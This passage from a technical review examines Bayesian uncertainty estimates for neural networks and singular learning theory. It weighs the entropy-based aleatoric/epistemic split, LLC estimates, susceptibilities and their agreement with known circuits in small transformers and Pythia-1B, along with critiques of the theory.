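If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are false. Generating the answers takes the most time. With the small model Gemma 4 E2B, *probly*'s software cut the time for 20 responses from about 66 seconds to 10 by generating them in a batch.

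Weight uncertainty could help identify a false answer that one network repeats every time if other plausible networks answer differently. It may also add nothing, because the sampled networks may share the same error. The experiments above do not settle this, since the Llama 3 test measured unfamiliar language and the *probly* tests of semantic entropy measured speed. Neither compared weight uncertainty with token probabilities or repeated sampling on false answers.

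### What the entropy split measures

The Llama 3 result depended on splitting the total entropy into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. Wimmer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these quantities don't behave as their names suggest. Suppose someone knows nothing about the probability of "cat", so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The average prediction is 0.5, which gives a total entropy of 0.693. The individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.5, so 0.5 counts as aleatoric and only 0.193 as epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 0.693 only if half of the networks are certain of "cat" and the other half are certain of "dog", so complete ignorance gets a much lower epistemic score than a conflict between two certainties.

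A defender can reply that the number is right and only its name is misleading. The epistemic part is how much uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if we learned which network is correct. The label would usually still be partly random once we knew its true probability, so a fall of 0.193 is correct. On this reading, the number is useful for deciding whether more information would help, but it doesn't measure ignorance in general. This also requires one of the networks to be correct. If they all share an error, learning which one is best would not correct it.

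The choice of entropy is also open to question. Uncertainty can instead be split using the zero-one loss, where the total is 1 minus the highest averaged probability. For networks A, B and C, which give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20, the total is 0.40, of which 0.15 is aleatoric and 0.25 epistemic. If B and C had given 0.60 and 0.55, the epistemic part would be zero, because all three networks would give the same class the highest probability. In the *probly* experiments, changing from the entropy split to the zero-one split lowered the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. It fell from 0.901 to 0.799 for a deep ensemble and from 0.838 to 0.608 for MC dropout. These changes are larger than most of the differences between methods. Entropy did best in almost every detection test, which supports using it in practice but doesn't establish what it measures.

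The strongest evidence against the split comes from active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. Epistemic uncertainty ought to be ideal for this because more data can remove it. On one of *probly*'s data sets, a table of numerical features, choosing by a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty gave an average accuracy of 78.3% over the labelling rounds, compared with 85.7% for its total uncertainty and 87.5% for an ordinary network that picked examples at random. On CIFAR-10, the two parts of the ensemble's uncertainty worked equally well, and both beat random choice by an ordinary network. The *probly* paper suggests that the estimates may be at fault rather than the idea, since a selection rule can't be better than the estimate it uses.

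Data with many labels per image allow a more direct check, because the spread of people's answers shows how ambiguous each image is. On one set of mouse-bone images, *probly* tested whether the range of label probabilities spanned by ten networks contained the distribution of people's labels. The range contained it for only 2% to 4% of the images, depending on how the range was built. On two other data sets, most methods succeeded for 20% to 30% of the images. The test is demanding, since every class probability has to match almost exactly and the human labels are themselves a sample. But a success rate of 3% means that the disagreement between networks badly understated their possible error.

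The split also worked as intended in a *probly* demonstration on simulated data. A random forest was learning from a stream of data when the inputs suddenly began to come from a different population. Its epistemic uncertainty rose briefly, then fell as it saw more examples. Its aleatoric uncertainty stayed higher because the new population's labels were noisier. The demonstration didn't use a neural network, so it doesn't show that the split works for neural networks.

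### Experiments that could decide these questions

Researchers could test the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by training networks on growing subsets of images that many people have labelled. For each test image, the aleatoric estimate should match the entropy of people's labels, and the epistemic estimate should predict how much the loss falls with more training data. If the loss did not fall more on images with high epistemic estimates than on others, the estimates would not measure epistemic uncertainty in these networks, even if they do in theory. Repeating the test on corrupted images, with HMC samples under both the standard prior and one matched to the inputs, would separate faults in the split from faults in the prior.

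For language models, a fair test would use one pre-trained model, one fine-tuning set and many questions with known answers. It would compare token probabilities, semantic entropy across ten answers from one network, and disagreement among ten adapters drawn from a posterior, each giving one answer. Adding ten adapters trained separately with SGD would show whether the posterior improves on an ordinary ensemble. The most informative questions would be those that the original model always gets wrong in the same way, because repeated sampling can't flag them. If the posterior adapters disagreed more on these than on questions the model gets right, weight uncertainty would provide information that one network can't. If they all gave the same wrong answer, the error would probably lie in the frozen pre-trained weights, and detecting it would require estimating uncertainty in those weights.

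## Whether posterior geometry identifies real mechanisms inside networks

The LLC estimator returns a number for any network, so its output alone is not evidence that the posterior's shape reflects the network's internal mechanisms. The evidence has to come from comparing the geometry with independently established findings, such as which attention heads carry out a known computation. Studies of small transformers report good agreement. The first such test on a pretrained language model with a billion weights found a much weaker match, most of which ordinary curvature could explain.

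### What critics and defenders agree on

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory can't explain why neural networks generalise because it abstracts away from the prior and from which functions the weights produce. Both affect what a network tends to learn. Patrick Foré replied that the learning coefficient does depend on how weights map to functions, and that it gives the Bayesian average's expected excess loss, $\lambda/n$. Foré suggested that deep learning researchers want to answer a different question.

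Commenting on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet conceded part of the criticism. Murfet thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Murfet valued the theory for understanding sudden transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it would probably help there. Experiments on the LLC can test this narrower claim.

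### Stages and head types in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout the training of two small transformers, a language model and a model that learned linear regression from examples in its input. They divided each training run into stages according to when the LLC changed, then examined the network's internal computations and behaviour over the same period. Most stages coincided with a recognisable change in both.

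The check is independent in that nobody used the internal computations to draw the boundaries between stages. But it is loose, because a training run has only a handful of stages, and the loss, the behaviour and the geometry all tend to change together when a network learns something.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the LLC of individual attention heads in a two-layer, attention-only language model of the same kind. For each head, the sampler varied that head's weights while every other weight stayed fixed. They could also compute the loss on a different data source to see which kind of data a head had specialised in. The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged, with a distinctive pattern for each type of head.

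This is stronger evidence than the match between stages, because a head's type is a claim about its mechanism. But it shows only that heads with different roles have different curves in a small network, not that someone could work out what an unfamiliar head does from the curves alone.

### Grokking

Cullen and colleagues explained grokking as a move to a region with a lower LLC. They tested this account on networks with one hidden layer that learned to add two numbers modulo a prime. The main experiment used a prime of 53 and 1,024 hidden units. They trained the network from 100 random starts and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed.

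The check here was validation performance, so the experiment connects the LLC with generalisation rather than with a particular algorithm. The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived also give their account less support than the measurements do. For the generalising solution they obtain

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2} K (3p - 1)$$

where $K$ is the number of hidden units and $p$ is the prime. With $K = 1{,}024$ and $p = 53$ this is 80,896. Half the number of weights is 81,408, so the formula treats almost every weight as constrained. Their formula for the memorising solution gives at most $pK/2 = 27{,}136$, which reverses the order that the account needs. The two figures aren't comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained network may have a lower coefficient than their generic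 formula predicts. The case for a falling LLC therefore rests on the measured curves.

The final LLC also grew in proportion to the width, although networks of every width generalised. An LLC measures a solution within one architecture, so comparing LLCs across architectures doesn't show which network has learned the simpler algorithm.

Cullen and colleagues also compared the LLC with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The two moved together until the network had generalised. After that the LLC kept falling while the trace rose, and they concluded that curvature alone is an incomplete measure of complexity. However, an estimate computed from curvatures alone can behave in the same way. Suppose the curvatures in three directions change from 99, 1 and 1 to 300, 0.01 and 0.01. The trace rises from 101 to 300, but the quadratic formula for the LLC estimate,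 half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, falls from 0.995 to 0.51 with a tether of strength 1. Showing that the LLC captures more than curvature therefore requires comparing it with the effective number of parameters as well as with the trace.

### Susceptibilities in language models

Susceptibilities measure how a component's freedom to vary would change if the training mix shifted slightly. The clearest match with a known mechanism comes from a language model with 3 million weights. According to Wang and Murfet, the second principal component of Baker and colleagues' susceptibility matrix linked patterns of repeated text to the induction circuit. This circuit is a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token after it will come again. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely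 after the next "Mr". Researchers had already identified such circuits by other means, so this result was a check on the method, but only for one well-known mechanism.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, give each token a vector of susceptibilities, one for each network component, and look for clusters of tokens with similar vectors. They say the earlier results were established in "very small language models". A cluster that people find meaningful, such as tokens that close a bracket, is good evidence that the measurements aren't noise. It's weaker evidence about mechanisms, because two tokens could respond alike if they have similar losses or occur in similar texts.

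Urdshals and colleagues (2026) applied estimates of this kind to Pythia models, which are openly released language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. Others have studied a reward model with 9 billion weights. Ji and colleagues point out that nobody had an independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with at this scale. The results therefore show that researchers can run the method on large models, but not that it finds mechanisms in them.

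### Choosing data to produce a mechanism

If susceptibilities describe how data shape a network's internals, it should also be possible to calculate which changes to the data would produce a chosen internal change. In one of two tests of this idea, Wang and Murfet reweighted tokens in the small language model's training data according to the pattern linked to the induction circuit. Giving more weight to the tokens most strongly tied to the circuit made it form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

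This experiment is more persuasive than the earlier correlational studies, but its result has a simpler explanation. Networks need text with repeated sequences to learn induction, so more of it should make the circuit form sooner whether or not the posterior is involved. A comparison with a simpler method, such as finding repeated sequences by text search, would show what the susceptibilities contribute.

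In the other experiment, which is harder to explain away, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks proper nesting, and the other checks only that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The algorithms give different answers for ")(", which has equal counts but wrong nesting.

When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). With 100,000 examples, raising one solution's LLC by 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the other by 316. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the training strings that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. These were strings that were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Retraining on data modified in this way changed the proportion of networks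 that learned each algorithm.

If both algorithms still fit the modified data perfectly, accuracy on that data can't explain why training favoured one of them. The result also supports the link between SGD and the posterior, since the theory predicts which algorithm the posterior gives more weight, and SGD did the training. But near-miss strings might also favour one algorithm for a reason unrelated to the LLC, such as making it easier to learn early in training. Wang and Murfet describe these as simple experiments.

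### A circuit checked by intervention

Ji and colleagues ran the hardest test so far. They used Pythia-1B, whose developers released 154 checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights during training. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP, a block of hidden units), for a total of 144 components. The task was to close nested brackets of four types, so that after "( [" the next closing bracket must be "]". A program can solve it by keeping a stack, a running list of the brackets still open.

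They identified the circuit without using any geometry, mainly by switching components off and measuring how much worse the model performed. The circuit has 26 components, which encode the brackets, update the stack, read off which bracket type is needed, choose the closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. To confirm it, they removed the part of the model's internal state that carries the stack. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

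They then measured how sharply the model's predictions change as each component's weights vary. Their main measure was total curvature, half the sum of the curvatures in all directions. They measured each component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and computing the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions. They compared the changes in curvature and causal effect from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median rank correlation across components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them. A fresh set of inputs gave similar results.

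That is weaker evidence of a link between geometry and mechanism than it seems, because the link is hardly specific to each component. When Ji and colleagues replaced a component's own causal effect with the median effect over the whole model, the correlation was 0.50. Most of the agreement comes from a trend that all the components share. This makes sense because a component's curvature depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues attribute only 21% of the change in a component's curvature to its own weights, 35% to the earlier layers that supply its input, and most of the rest to the parts of the network that use its output.

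The table gives median correlations between changes in three geometric measures and changes in causal effect:

| Measure | Own effect, all components | Model-wide median effect | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, other 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Curvature when the output is scaled | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| LLC estimate, counting constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

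The middle row measures how the predictions respond to scaling the component's output slightly up or down. Switching a component off scales its output to zero, so this is a smaller version of the same intervention and the high correlation is unsurprising. It is a useful measure of a component's importance, but it doesn't need a posterior.

The LLC estimate is more specific to each component than total curvature is, which favours the theory. But it barely tracks the growth of the components that make up the circuit, which are the ones that matter most. Ji and colleagues explain that these components gain influence along directions the data already constrain, so a count of constrained directions doesn't change. They give the example of a model whose output is $s\theta$ plus noise of variance 1, with $\theta$ trained to 1. The expected loss is $s^2(\theta - 1)^2/2$, so the LLC is 1/2 for any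 nonzero $s$. Setting $\theta$ to zero raises the loss by 0.005 if $s = 0.1$ and by 50 if $s = 10$.

Curvature can also miss the importance of redundant components. In the model $f = a + b - ab$ with $a = b = 1$, setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Varying one weight at a time therefore shows no constraint. In Pythia-1B, the eight heads of the first layer back one another up in this way. The sum of their curvatures correlated at 0.71 with the sum of their separate effects, but at only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together. Measuring pairs of components jointly recovered a little of the missing information. For pairs in the circuit, a measure of how the two components interact correlated at about 0.15 with the part of their joint effect that curvature couldn't explain, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

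The agreement also depended on the text. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of all 144 components by LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by causal effect on the artificial brackets. For brackets in natural text the correlation was 0.16, and for attention heads alone it was slightly negative. The natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and nobody had identified a circuit for the natural-text brackets.

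The correlations also depended on the choice of tether. These figures come from a tether that lets each weight vary in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. With a tether of equal width for every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The practical estimate of the LLC depends on how the model is parameterised, although the exact LLC doesn't, so a study could find strong or weak agreement depending on a setting that the theory doesn't fix.

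### What the sampler does at a billion weights

Published LLC estimates for large models rely on SGLD, and Ji and colleagues checked how far it moves the weights. The noise added at each step has a variance equal to the step size. After 160 steps of size 0.00001, the noise alone moves a weight by about $\sqrt{160 \times 0.00001} = 0.04$, which is several times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. The standard tether, with a strength of 100, does little to limit this movement because it holds a weight only to within about 0.1 of its trained value.

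They ran the sampler on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, with two chains each. A chain passed if its final weights left the predictions almost unchanged, which required among other things a KL divergence of at most 0.02 from the trained model:

| Sampler settings | Typical movement, relative to weight size | Chains that passed | KL divergence from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
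| Standard tether, step size 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
| Standard tether, step size 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |
| Tether 10,000 times as strong, step size 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 |

The strong tether keeps the predictions intact only because it outweighs the gradient of the loss. With the standard tether, nearly all the estimates were negative, with a median of −172 at the smaller step size, because the chains lowered the loss on the bracket task, in effect training the model further.

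This doesn't prove that the published values for large models are wrong. Ji and colleagues used the standard software's default settings on their own task and did not rerun earlier studies. Their model also hadn't mastered the brackets, so its trained weights were not at a minimum of that loss, which violates an assumption of the estimator. On the general text a model was trained on, the weights should be closer to a minimum and negative estimates less likely. But with the same settings, the noise would still move the weights just as far.

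A published LLC at this scale is therefore best read as the network's response to a large disturbance, unless the study shows that its samples preserved the predictions. That response can still be informative. Ji and colleagues found that estimates from samples that had moved far correlated at 0.46 with how well the model represented the distance to the last open bracket, which none of their local measures tracked. But changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimate followed a slow trend and did not show when the representation formed.

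Near this model's trained weights, the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate added almost no information beyond curvature, which researchers can compute without sampling. In the region where predictions hold, the loss was so close to quadratic that everything beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate at the sharpest posterior checked. The estimate that was compared with causal effects at the final checkpoint ranked the components almost exactly as total curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997.

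### How far the theory reaches

Dmitry Vaintrob objects in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that Watanabe's theorem holds when the amount of data grows without limit while the network stays fixed, but real networks have an enormous number of weights. The theorem also needs some directions to be exactly flat, and even a tiny curvature in those directions can change the result.

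The loss $u^2 + 0.000001\,v^2$ has an exact learning coefficient of 1, because it curves in both directions. With a standard Gaussian prior and T = 1, the quadratic formula gives an estimate of 0.51 for 10,000 examples, 0.83 for a million and 1.00 for a hundred million. In a network with curvatures of every size, the estimate would keep rising as more examples made flatter directions contribute, so there would be no stable value to report.

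Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, each tenfold increase in the sharpness of the posterior multiplied the estimate by about four, and the estimate never levelled off. An estimate at one temperature is therefore a count of the directions stiffer than a threshold the researcher chooses.

Vaintrob gives two further cases. The first is an analysis of modular addition in which a network learns by drawing each hidden unit's weights from a fixed distribution, so the free energy depends on the number of units rather than on a singular point. The second is the approximation of a trained weight matrix by a product of thinner ones. The theory gives a definite answer if some of the matrix's directions have exactly zero strength and a clear gap separates them from the rest. In trained networks the strengths fall off gradually, and Vaintrob reports that the theory's prediction then fails even as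 a first approximation.

Defenders reply that how well the infinite-data limit describes real networks is an empirical question, and that the formula did predict the switch from pentagon to hexagon in the small compression network. That network has few weights, so this result doesn't answer an objection about large ones. Vaintrob still values the susceptibility work and the LLC measurements, but thinks researchers should describe them in the language of physics, as measured responses of a system, rather than as confirmations of Watanabe's theorem. Ji and colleagues' results support this reading, because their measurements were repeatable and related to the circuit even though the estimate had no limiting value.

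### Experiments that could settle it

The fairest test uses networks whose mechanisms are known. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) computes susceptibilities for a system whose weights were constructed to encode the program of a Turing machine, an idealised computer. For trained networks, researchers could use the parentheses task, training several hundred transformers on data that fit both algorithms and using strings such as ")(" to find out which one each network had learned. Someone who had not seen the results would then try to predict them from the geometry on the training data. If LLC estimates or susceptibilities predicted the algorithm better than the full set of curvatures did, the posterior's shape would carry information about mechanisms that curvature misses; otherwise, curvature would be enough.

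The most useful step for large models would be to repeat the published Pythia estimates and report how far the samples moved, how much the predictions changed and how the estimate varied with temperature and tether. The bracket test also needs repeating on other circuits, with natural text and several models. The main question is whether a component's geometry correlates clearly more strongly with its own causal effect than with the model-wide trend, including for the components that carry out the computation.
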